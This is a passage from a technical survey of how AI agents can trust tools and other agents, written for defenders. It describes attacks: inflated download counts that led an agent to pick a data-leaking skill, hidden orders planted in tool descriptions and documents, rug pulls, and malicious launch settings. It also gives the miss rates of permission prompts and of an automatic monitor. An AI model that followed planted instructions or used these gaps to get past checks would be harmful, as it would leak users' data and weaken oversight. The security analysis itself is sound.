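In security research, *Sybils* are false identities controlled by one person. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's blockchain account. A new account usually needs a little currency for fees, and the ledger records who sent it. When several reviewers' accounts traced back to the same first sender, directly or through other accounts, the researchers flagged those reviewers as a possible coordinated campaign.

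This rule can flag unrelated people. Two strangers may share a first sender if they withdrew their first coins from the same exchange, or if the same company set up their accounts. The study excludes senders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but it describes no exception for exchanges. It also doesn't compare the flags with a set of known Sybils, so the error rate is unknown.

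The rule can also miss real campaigns, because an operator can fund each account from a different source. It leaves out one of the clearest cases in the study, which the group found by another method. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

Coordinated ratings aren't necessarily dishonest, either. A monitoring service could use many accounts to test whether agents respond, and report the results truthfully. On BNB Smart Chain, one sender had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. Most of these ratings were 70, an odd score to give an agent you're promoting. Where an agent also had ratings from other reviewers, removing the flagged ones typically raised its score by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain but lowered it by 11 on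 Ethereum. Only the Ethereum result looks like self-promotion. The flagged reviewers may therefore not be independent, but this doesn't prove fraud. The lack of independence would still matter to a buyer, because 20 accounts with one owner provide only one opinion.

### Downloads, stars and top lists

Tool and skill registries mostly show download counts, which can be a poor measure of use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that the counts for MCP servers record installations, not tool calls. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day can add a download every day, while a remote server can have thousands of users and no downloads.

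The counts are also easy to inflate. In early 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill for the assistant now called OpenClaw and put a harmless backdoor in it. He told The Stack that he had raised the skill's download count above 4,000 by requesting the same download in a loop. The skill topped the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

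By March, ClawHub was limiting repeated downloads, but *Hijacking trust*, by the security firm Silverfort, describes a way around the limits. ClawHub's developers had accidentally left the function that increases the download count open to the public. Silverfort published a working skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. Like the leaking converter, it also made an undeclared upload, which sent the user's name and the computer's network name to Silverfort's server. After Silverfort requested more than 20,000 false downloads, the skill ranked first in its category, and it ran about 3,900 times in six days. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, it picked theirs and cited its high score, which depended partly on downloads. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc attackers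 had also inflated download counts and ratings.

Even genuine popularity is weak evidence of safety. Guo and colleagues, who built SkillProbe, audited only skills among ClawHub's 2,500 most downloaded, and found potential risks as often in the top 100 as in the less popular ones. In the MCP registry, Kraishan found no clear correlation between a server's GitHub stars and his scanner's warnings. But after he adjusted for differences such as code size and age, each additional unit on a logarithmic scale of stars was associated with 22% lower odds of a serious warning. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only 56% of the warnings he checked by hand were correct, and such errors tend to make a relationship look weaker.

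Most packages have no public feedback to consult. Xiong and Zhang, a different team from the one behind the blockchain study, found that the top 10% of skills on ClawHub had received 47% of all downloads, while 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Sorting a list by downloads can widen the gap between popular and less popular skills, because users tend to install what they see first.

People can also manipulate star counts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) found that most suspected fake stars between 2019 and 2024 promoted short-lived malware projects, and that AI projects were among the main other recipients. The stars attracted attention for less than two months, but that may be long enough for a malicious project. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) flagged 27.7% of the 146,655 stars of Langflow, a well-known framework for building agents, mostly because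 the accounts had been created on the day they gave the star. People may have joined GitHub after watching a tutorial and starred the project it used, so this doesn't prove that anyone bought the stars.

### Would better ratings expose the leaking converter?

The usual proposal is to give some ratings more weight than others, for example by counting only those from paying customers. A registry would have to verify the payments itself, because reviewers can write anything in the proof-of-payment field. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such a proof, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Even a verified payment can be a sham, since a seller can pay itself from a second account and lose only the fees. Counting only paid ratings would also give more weight to praise for the leaking converter, because its satisfied customers really paid.

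Another option is to weight ratings by the rater's standing. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a network in which participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another. A seller can create a thousand identities that vouch for each other, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest participants extend to the group. The method limits the influence of false ratings without identifying them, but it would also give little weight to an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet. It doesn't help against the leaking converter, because a respected reviewer who checks only the converted text can't see the upload either.

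A trusted operator, such as a company that runs its own registry, can remove fake reviews. It can also run the converter on a monitored computer and catch the upload, but that protection comes from the test, not from the ratings. Users also have to know which tools the operator has actually approved. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reports that the security firm Manifold found 23 plugins from unrelated accounts under the official-looking names @openclaw and @clawhub.

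Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to ERC-8004, which they have not yet built or tested. The leaking converter would do well under all of them:

| Recommendation | Effect on the leaking converter |
|---|---|
| Hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are live | None, because it is live |
| Give each tag a fixed unit and range | Its ratings are high on any scale |
| Use a median or trimmed mean, and cap each reviewer's influence | Its many satisfied users still decide the score |
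| Tie ratings to a verified payment or task | Its users can supply the evidence |
| Make influence more expensive as more money is at stake, for example through a deposit | Honest users have little reason to fear losing a dispute |
| Treat accounts with the same funder as one reviewer | Its users are independent of one another |

These changes would still be worth making, because they would make it harder to promote the empty converter with ratings from invented customers. But the third, which is designed to ignore a single malicious rating, would also ignore the rating of the only reviewer who found a leak. Suppose 199 users give the leaking converter 100 points, and one user, who has recorded its network traffic, gives it zero. The mean falls only to 99.5, and the median stays at 100.

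A registry could avoid this by showing such findings separately from the score, along with the version tested and the recording. Others could then repeat the test, which they would need to do because a competitor could fake a leak report as easily as a seller can fake a good review.

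## What do signatures and cryptographic proofs establish?

A recording that exposes the leaking converter helps other users only if they can tell that they are getting the version in the recording. Signatures and related techniques can establish such facts, including who published a description, whether anyone has altered it, and which program is running on a remote machine. Most of them can't establish that the description is true. For example, the maker of the leaking converter can put a valid signature on the false statement "the file never leaves it".

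### Signing an Agent Card

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a given text, and the check fails if even one character has changed since signing.

A2A has had a field for signatures since version 0.3, and version 1.0 fixed the procedure. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes it:

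1. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
2. It signs this text with the private key and adds the signature to the card. It can also add the name of the key and a web address for the public key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form, obtains the public key and checks the signature.

The standard form is necessary because two programs can write the same card differently, which could make a genuine card fail the check. For example, two common libraries, one in Rust and one in Python, put the fields in different orders, according to Docs.rs' *car-a2a 0.6.0*, the documentation of a program that connects agents through A2A.

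Signing a card protects its integrity but does not establish identity, according to Ghumare. Suppose an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which clients send their tasks. The original signature no longer matches the card, but the attacker can sign the altered copy with their own key, and that signature is valid. The client therefore has to know which key belongs to the real publisher. Downloading the key from an address in the card doesn't solve this, because the attacker can supply that address as well.

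A signature made with the right key shows only that someone with access to that key signed the card. The *Card signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, advises developers to keep the key, where possible, out of the program that serves the card. An intruder who takes over that program then can't simply copy the key.

An ordinary program should check the signature, because a language model might accept a card that merely claims to have a valid one. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposal for a trust protocol between agents, cites Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues on the limits of putting a language model in sole charge of security procedures, and concludes that trust mechanisms should work independently of the model.

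### What do the protocols require?

Neither A2A nor MCP requires publishers to sign anything. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists signatures among a card's optional fields. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the A2A specification recommends that clients verify any signature present. The client's operator still has to decide which signers to accept and what to do when a publisher withdraws a key.

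If signatures are optional, an attacker can alter a signed card and delete its signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will accept the altered card. A client could prevent this by remembering which publishers have signed before and rejecting unsigned cards from them.

Signed cards seem to be rare, although the evidence is limited. In a sample of 17 agents, none had a signed card. Many published cards aren't even readable. API Evangelist, Kin Lane's site, found 65 published cards and could read only ten of them as A2A cards. It attributes the errors to the fact that publishers get no feedback from a validator or registry when their card is wrong.

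MCP offers even less. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), reports that MCP does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or content. A client trusts a server because of its web address or its location on the user's disk. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that tool names have to be unique only within one server. Two servers can therefore offer tools with the same name, and the protocol doesn't tie either tool to the provider the user intended.

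Registries don't necessarily verify capabilities. A2A still had no standard registry in September 2026, according to Ghumare. Amazon's AgentCore service includes a registry for companies that run many agents. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) found that this registry provides search, access rules and a record of activity, but doesn't verify capabilities.

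### Noticing a change

*Pinning* lets a user detect some changes to a tool without the seller's help. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text or file. Two different files practically never have the same hash. When the user approves a tool, the client calculates and stores the hash of what the user approved. On each later connection it calculates the hash again, and if the two differ, it stops and asks the user.

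Pinning works well against a converter that runs on the user's computer and later changes, if the hash covers the code as well as the description. It would have flagged the altered version of postmark-mcp, but not AIR's brand-landingpage skill, whose package never changed. For a remote server, the client can hash only the description, and the operator can change the code at any time.

The main practical problem is that harmless changes are common. About half of the servers Kraishan compared had changed between versions. If every change produces a warning, users will probably learn to dismiss the warnings. Showing exactly which words or lines changed would make them more useful. Refusing all updates is a poor alternative because users would also miss security fixes.

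### ETDI, a proposal for signed tools

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures, version numbers and stored hashes to MCP. Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a provider signs each tool's complete definition, including its name, description, input and output formats, version number and the permissions it needs. Any change to the definition requires a new version and a new signature.

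When the client receives a definition, it first checks the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails. What it does next depends on what the user has approved before:

| Definition the client receives | What the client does |
|---|---|
| First contact with the tool | Asks the user to approve it |
| Same version, same hash | Accepts it |
| Same version, different hash | Reports tampering and asks for a new approval |
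| Newer version | Asks for a new approval |
| Older version | Warns, accepts or blocks, depending on its settings |

The proposal can express permissions through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. An identity provider, such as the company's login service, gives the tool a token tied to one version and one set of permissions, and can revoke the token if something goes wrong. An extension would also check each call against written rules to limit harm.

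Bhatt and colleagues describe ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning and rug pulls, but both claims need qualification. They use "tool poisoning" to mean a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one. ETDI makes this much harder because the impostor lacks the real provider's key. It doesn't address poisoning in the usual sense of orders hidden in a tool's description. The maker of the instructing converter can sign a description that contains such orders, and the user will see an approval request with a valid signature.

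The paper's own example of a rug pull shows the limit. A tool called "Daily Wallpaper" sets a new background picture each day. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool keeps the same name and version number.

ETDI's hash covers the definition, which the provider has not changed. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the definition could also include a hash of the tool's *API contract*, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. But the wallpaper tool can accept the same requests and return the same answers while it searches the documents, so the signature and the hash would both pass. The search would fail only if the host application enforced the permissions and kept the tool out of the documents folder.

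ETDI also needs providers and clients to adopt it and someone to manage the keys. Bhatt and colleagues expect delays from the extra checks and worry about how to explain repeated approval requests to users. They have published code to show that the design is feasible, but the paper reports no measurements of the delay or how many attacks the design stops.

### From source code to package

Many developers publish their source code, and a user or scanner can read it before installing the finished package. But a dishonest developer could show harmless code on GitHub and put something else in the package. *Build provenance* addresses this problem:

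1. A build service that the developer doesn't control fetches a particular version of the source code.
2. It builds the package and calculates the package's hash.
3. It signs a statement that the package with this hash came from that version of the source.
4. The user's installation program checks the signature and compares the hash with the package it has downloaded.

Provenance makes the source worth reading, because the reader knows that the package contains the same code. The counts of false descriptions also depend on this match, since Shi's group judged servers by their source code. If a package differs from its source, the group's verdict may not apply to what users install.

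Provenance does not replace reading the source. If the leaking converter's upload is in the published source, the build service will still certify that the package was built from that source. The upload could also be in an outside library, which would need its own provenance statement and someone to read its source. When the converter runs on the seller's machine, the user can't see whether the seller has installed the certified package or another one.

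### Which program is running on the other machine?

*Hardware attestation* can answer that question. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a *trusted execution environment*, which is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor, and the check works roughly as follows:

1. The client sends the server a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
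2. The processor calculates the hash of the program in the protected area.
3. It signs the hash, the random number and a fresh public key that belongs to the protected program.
4. The client checks the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the hash with that of a program it trusts.
5. If both are right, the client encrypts the PDF with the fresh key, so that only the protected program can read it.

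Attestation is strong evidence for the honest converter on a remote server. The client knows which code will handle the contract, and if someone has inspected that code and found no upload, the operator can't substitute another version undetected. No other technique in this section detects a change in a remote converter's code when its description stays the same. But attestation covers only what the processor measured. A program that fetches further instructions after it starts can change its behaviour without changing its hash, much as AIR's skill did.

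The method needs the seller's cooperation, suitable hardware and a program that someone other than the seller has been able to inspect. It also replaces trust in the seller with trust in the hardware's manufacturer. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares ways for agents to decide to trust one another, lists limited availability, hardware costs, supply-chain risks and *side channels* among the problems. Side channels are unintended leaks of information, for instance through the time a calculation takes, and are a particular concern here because the seller may have the machine in its own building.

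Attestation could also help a customer who suspects that a service is running a cheaper model than advertised. For this, the hash has to cover the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This works for an open model because anyone can download its weights and hash them. A reseller of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so at best it could prove that its program forwards each request unchanged to the model's developer.

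### Proving that a model gave an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A provider could use one to show which model produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. It first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. With each answer, it then supplies a proof of the following statement, where x is the request, y the answer, c the commitment and f the model's calculation:

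> There are weights w such that commitment(w) = c and f(w, x) = y

The client can check the proof without seeing w or running the model. If the provider used a cheaper model for this answer, it can't produce a valid proof. The client still needs a reason to believe that c belongs to the advertised model, such as a statement signed by the model's developer. The proof also has to cover the random sampling used to generate the answer. Otherwise, the provider could generate many answers and submit the one it prefers.

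The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to account for the whole calculation. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each *token*, or piece of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, or 70 trillion for an answer of 500 tokens, not counting the text it has to read. Constructing the proof takes further computation. Hu and Rong list two drawbacks, the time it takes to generate proofs and the effort of translating a task into a provable form, and recommend proofs only for steps with serious consequences. A conventional PDF converter performs far fewer operations than a large model, so proving its work should be more practical.

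Having someone else repeat a random sample of the work takes less computation. This is one of the options planned for ERC-8004's validation registry, which is unused. Repeating 5% of the answers adds about 5% to the computation. The chance that k false answers all go undetected is then 0.95 to the power of k, which falls below 5% at about 60 false answers. This deters a provider that cheats regularly, but a single false answer would go undetected 95% of the time. The checker also needs access to the same model and the customers' requests, which may be confidential.

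A cryptographic proof can do much to address hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently, only if it covers the correctness of the answer, as it can for a sum. A proof that a certain model wrote a legal opinion is equally valid when the opinion is wrong. Hu and Rong say that proofs do much to address hallucination, but they also write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment", meaning that an agent can correctly prove that it has carried out a harmful policy.

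A zero-knowledge proof alone can't certify that no personal data left a protected environment. It shows that one calculation took place, but the operator may have copied the data before that calculation started. That assurance requires both hardware that gives only the protected program access to the data and an inspection of that program.

### An auditor's signature

All the techniques so far leave it to the user to find out whether the converter works. An auditor can test it and sign the result. Such a signed statement is called a *credential*, and for the converter it might contain the following (invented) details:

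```json
{
  "auditor": "Example Test Laboratory",
  "tool": "convert_pdf, version 1.2",
  "codeHash": "9f3c...",
  "result": "Correct text on 2,970 of 3,000 scanned pages; no outgoing connections in 3,000 recorded runs",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-31"
}
```

The client checks the auditor's signature, the expiry date and whether the auditor has withdrawn the credential. It also has to check that the credential belongs to this tool. If the credential named only the product, the seller could replace the code and keep the credential. When the credential includes the code's hash, a user who installs the converter can compare that hash with the hash of their copy, and a user of a remote converter can check it through hardware attestation.

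Combining an audit with attestation gives the best protection for a remote tool. The auditor establishes what a program does, and the processor's attestation establishes that the same program is running. The protection is still limited by the audit, which can miss an upload with a hidden trigger.

Hu and Rong call this form of trust "Brief". They point out that it is stronger than self-praise because a seller's prompt can't produce a valid credential from someone else. But auditors can be careless or dependent on the companies they assess, and a few dominant auditors could decide who gets to sell. Customers may also read too much into a credential, such as when the seller displays it for kinds of document that the auditor never tested. Hu and Rong recommend short validity periods, quick withdrawal and a choice of several auditors.

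### What the techniques do for the converters

A pass in the table means that the technique gives no warning. The last column shows what the user depends on.

| Technique | Empty | Leaking | Instructing | Changing | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed description | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the seller signs the change or alters only the code | A seller who signs |
| Stored hash | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught if the hash covers the part that changes | Nothing from the seller for the description; the files for the code |
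| Build provenance | Passes, but makes an inspection of the source reliable | As for the empty one | Passes | Passes, but links each new version to its source | A cooperating seller and open code |
| Hardware attestation | Caught if the client accepts only inspected code | Caught on the same condition | Passes unless the inspection covered the description | Caught if the measured code changes | A cooperating seller, special hardware and code open to an inspector |
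| Zero-knowledge proof of the conversion | Caught | Passes | Passes | Caught only if it stops converting correctly | A cooperating seller; the code can stay secret from users |
| Auditor's credential | Caught | Caught if the tests or the code reveal the upload | Caught if the auditor reads the description | Caught if the client can match the code with the credential | An auditor with access to the tool, and to the code for a full check |

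A signature on the instructing converter can even be harmful if people take it as a sign of safety. It does leave evidence, because the publisher can't easily deny having signed the instructions.

A seller can sign its results as well as its description. If the empty converter returns filler and signs it together with a hash of the original PDF, the customer can later show what the converter returned for that file. These records have to be complete, because a seller who chooses which actions to record will leave out those that make it look bad. Neither main protocol provides such records. Kang and Diponegoro found no tamper-evident log in MCP, and A2A's optional Traceability extension only adds reference numbers for following a request from one agent to the next.

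### When should proof replace self-description?

Hu and Rong argue that the answer depends on how much harm an action could do. They distinguish six bases for trust:

| Basis | What the user relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The seller's own description | Nobody has verified it |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be wrong or the credential out of date |
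| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence | It is costly and covers only what someone has specified |
| Stake | A deposit that the seller can lose | Somebody has to detect the misconduct |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier customers | Sellers can fake it, and it comes after the harm |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | It doesn't prevent harm within the limits |

They conclude that none of these is enough alone and propose four tiers. The lowest tier covers public queries and drafts, where an agent may rely on claims and whatever credentials are available. The second covers small, reversible changes and payments, and adds signed requests, narrow permissions and small deposits. The third covers actions with serious consequences. It requires attestation, a cryptographic proof or agreement among several independent checkers, and a good reputation can't replace them.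 In the fourth, where lives are at stake, people must also approve the action. The platform is supposed to detect when an agent attempts something above its current tier and require the additional evidence first.

It makes sense to check more thoroughly when more is at stake, but the tiers are a design proposal that the paper doesn't test, and the converters show two difficulties with it. The first is how the platform would recognise a dangerous action. Converting contract.pdf changes nothing and, according to the tool's description, sends nothing anywhere, so it looks like a task for the lowest tier. But the leaking converter does send data, and its description is false on exactly this point. A platform that relies on sellers' descriptions will therefore demand the least evidence from tools that hide their dangerous behaviour. It should set the tier by what the agent is about to hand over,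 in this case a confidential contract, and by what the user will do with the result. The platform or the user can know both without asking the seller.

The second difficulty is that high stakes don't make every proof useful. Let p be the chance that the seller's claim is false, L the loss if it is, and d the share of false claims that a given proof would expose. Leaving aside any deterrent effect, the proof is worth its cost only if

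> cost < p × d × L

If 4% of converters were empty and a wrong text would cost the user $500, a proof that exposed all of them would be worth up to $20. A proof of correct conversion has d = 0 for the leaking converter, so it is worth nothing there, however confidential the contract is. Hu and Rong recognise that a protocol must specify what a seller has to prove, but their tiers mainly set how strong the evidence should be.

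For some services, no available proof covers what the client most needs to know. A client who buys legal advice wants to know whether it is right, but cryptography can at most show which model wrote it. Under Hu and Rong's scheme, this client would reach the third tier and receive an attestation of the model. An auditor's credential based on cases with known answers would be less rigorous, but it would address the accuracy of the advice.

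## How can harm be limited when the advertisement is false?

A PDF converter without a network connection can't upload a contract, even if nobody has noticed that its description is false. Limits like this work well against leaks on the user's own computer, but they take effort to set up and can break legitimate tools. Asking the user to confirm risky steps protects less, because most people approve almost everything. Designs that keep outside text away from the model that plans the work stopped nearly all attacks in tests, but agents using them failed many more ordinary tasks.

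### Only the access the job needs

*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access its job requires. To convert contract.pdf, a program needs only to read that file and return text. The user can enforce this limit by running the converter in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine, that holds only this file and has no network connection. The leaking converter can still read the contract, but its upload fails. A log of the failed connection would reveal the undeclared upload. The user still gets the text, unless the seller wrote the code to stop when the upload fails, in which case the user gets an error message.

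A sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that if its coding agent, Claude Code, were hijacked, it could send out private keys over an open network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network. In a sandbox with an open network, the leaking converter couldn't upload the rest of the disk, but it would still upload the contract.

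Some honest tools need network access, such as a converter that openly uses a cloud service to read scanned pages. The user can allow such a tool to connect only to that service. This protects the file less than blocking all connections, because the service's operator receives it. If the allowed service is a general storage or code-sharing site, an attacker may also have an account there and receive the file through it.

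Each exception also means work for the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure every new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

An agent's sandbox may not cover all of its tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. A user who installed the leaking converter as an MCP server would have to run either the server or the whole agent in a container or virtual machine to restrict it.

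The seller may supply settings that undo the isolation. An MCP server usually comes with launch settings for the user to copy into the host application. Zhao and colleagues describe a set that starts the server in a container, which looks safe, but gives the container access to the entire disk. In their 2025 tests, attacks through launch settings succeeded in all 15 attempts on each of ten host-model combinations. Malicious code inside a tool's function also ran every time, because no host compared a server's behaviour with its declared function. They recommend that hosts refuse excessive launch settings and that users run servers from an account with as few rights as possible.

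None of this works for a converter that runs on the seller's machine, since the file has to leave the user's computer. The user can only limit what they send, for example to the page with the notice period, if they already know which page that is.

### Turning the description into a limit

A host could take a tool's limits from the tool's own description. The converter's description promises that the file never leaves the computer, so the converter needs no network. Its only input is the location of a PDF, so it needs to read that PDF and nothing else. As a set of permissions, this might look as follows (the format is invented):

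```json
{
  "tool": "convert_pdf",
  "read": ["contract.pdf"],
  "write": [],
  "network": []
}
```

The operating system or sandbox then blocks everything that isn't on the list. In the notation of Shi's group, perfect enforcement limits a tool's actual effects to those that the code attempts and the description discloses:

> Ψ_act ∩ Ψ_claim

When a tool's permissions are limited to what its advertisement claims, the tool can't use functions the seller has hidden. The seller of a converter that secretly uploads users' data can either keep the false description and have the upload blocked, or disclose the upload and risk losing customers.

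The difficult step is translating a tool's written description into permissions. "Process local files" doesn't specify which files, or whether the tool may change them. A machine-readable list of permissions, such as the signed one in ETDI, would avoid the guesswork, but the host would still have to enforce it.

Skill packages show what happens without enforcement. A package can list tools in its header, but Pandey and colleagues point out that this list grants access and doesn't restrict it. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without asking for confirmation, and all other tools remain available. Only 770 of the 6,061 packages with a readable header had such a list, and 59% of these lists left out something the package could do, most often running commands or using the network. The format has no term for reading passwords or environment variables.

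Earlier studies of phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found the opposite error, with developers requesting more access than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, since an app can't use access it hasn't requested, but a skill package can. If agents started enforcing the existing access lists, many honest packages would probably stop working. Their developers might then request too much access, as app developers did, which would make the limits less protective.

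### Dangerous packages without bad intent

Limits on access are still needed when packages are checked for malice, because most of the packages that could do serious damage show no sign of it. Pandey and colleagues rated 6,309 packages on two scales, one for signs of malicious intent and one, from 0 to 10, for *exposure*, or how much harm the package's powers could do. A language model read each package and assigned every finding to one of the scales. The ability to run commands or read files did not count as a sign of malice on its own. The researchers chose packages from different levels of popularity without first screening them for suspicious content, but left out the most popular ones and those that nobody used.

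| Verdict on intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Of the 1,621 packages with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81%) were judged benign. A marketplace that removed every suspicious and malicious package would still offer all of these. Many may need their powers, as a backup program needs to read files and send them somewhere. But those powers would also be useful to an attacker who hijacked the agent or took over the package author's account. The researchers found 628 packages with a particularly risky combination: access to private data, contact with outside text and a way to send data out.

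A package directs an agent to use rights the agent already has, and installing it adds no new ones. A limit on the agent's session therefore applies to every package in that session, including those that a scanner wrongly passed.

The verdicts on intent have some human support: the researchers read in full 140 randomly chosen packages that the scanner called benign and found no missed threat. This puts the share of missed threats below about 2.1%, so up to 125 of the 5,971 packages called benign could still be threats, compared with the 206 called malicious. The exposure scores are a model's estimates, and the same model produced findings for both scales. A package that looked hostile may therefore also have received a higher exposure score, which could partly explain why no suspicious package had low exposure.

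### Do users read what they approve?

Many agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. In an early count by Anthropic, users of Claude Code accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

The later post also reports an experiment on carelessness, in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

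The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. They may often have done so for reasons unrelated to safety, but they had evidently read the plans. It therefore seems better to ask rarely, and only about steps with serious consequences, such as sending a file to someone new.

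Reading requests carefully wouldn't expose the leaking converter, because its requests look normal. When the instructing converter triggers a request to email a stranger, careful reading could expose it, provided that the request shows the address.

In Anthropic's automatic check, a language model reviews the agent's riskier calls. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but it can't detect what a tool's code does once it runs, so it would also miss the leaking converter's upload.

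### Keeping outside text away from the plan

A developer can build an agent so that outside text never reaches the model that chooses its actions, instead of reviewing those actions one by one. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. A *planner* reads the user's request and decides what to do, while a *quarantined model* reads outside material but can't call any tools.

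Suppose a user asks the agent to find the notice period in contract.pdf and email it to a lawyer. CaMeL's planner writes a short program before anyone has opened the file. In simplified form, it might be:

```python
text = convert_pdf(path="contract.pdf")
period = quarantined_model("Find the notice period", text)
send_email(to="lawyer@example.com", body=period)
```

An ordinary program, the *interpreter*, then carries out these lines and calls the tools. If the contract contains a hidden order to email it to someone else, only the quarantined model reads that order. That model may return a false notice period, but it can't add a fourth line for the interpreter to carry out.

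Attackers can still tamper with the data. For example, if the lawyer's address came from a web page, an attacker could change the address without changing the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels before each call.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for readers in a related Microsoft design. If a value z is made from x and y, and the agent wants to send z to a group of recipients R, then

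> readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
>
> Send z only if R ⊆ readers(z)

If only the user and the lawyer may read the contract, only they may read any summary of it, so the agent can't get around the rule by rephrasing the text.

### What the tests showed

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. It tested each of five models against 949 attacks hidden in the data that tools returned. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded when every agent in the system used it.

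This defence lowered the agents' success rate on a separate set of 112 work tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the planner has to write its program without seeing any results. The researchers had to add the exact format of each tool's output to its description, because the planner could not otherwise write code to process it. Planning in advance is also impossible for a task such as "do everything on the list in this email".

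Nearly all of CaMeL's security gain came from two older models. It reduced the success rate of attacks from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. For these two models, CaMeL caused many ordinary tasks to fail while stopping very few attacks. Its advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may be due to the test's use of fixed attacks, and that in another large test, stronger attacks adapted to their target succeeded against every leading model.

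The researchers had also switched off the rules on who may read or receive data, so their figures cover only the separation of planning from data. In *SPA* (2026), which describes a similar design, adding such tracking to a plan fixed in advance reduced successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. With tracking, the system stopped the agent in about half of the runs, typically because it was about to pass a tool's output to a more sensitive tool. Copying the notice period from a contract into a user's calendar, for example, requires this kind of step.

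*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. The later measurements are less favourable, and Kolluri and colleagues report a loss in task performance of up to 30% in earlier tests of CaMeL and a similar design.

Newer designs aim to recover some of the lost tasks. *APPA* (2026) gives an agent permitted ways to continue after a block instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, takes the security rules into account when planning and requests a human decision only if it can't satisfy them. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. In tests, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than the design it extends. The tests involved no real users, and the researchers assumed that a person would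 approve the actions in successful runs. A careless approval can also do more harm when it covers a whole email, because it allows all ten actions at once.

### Are poisoned descriptions covered?

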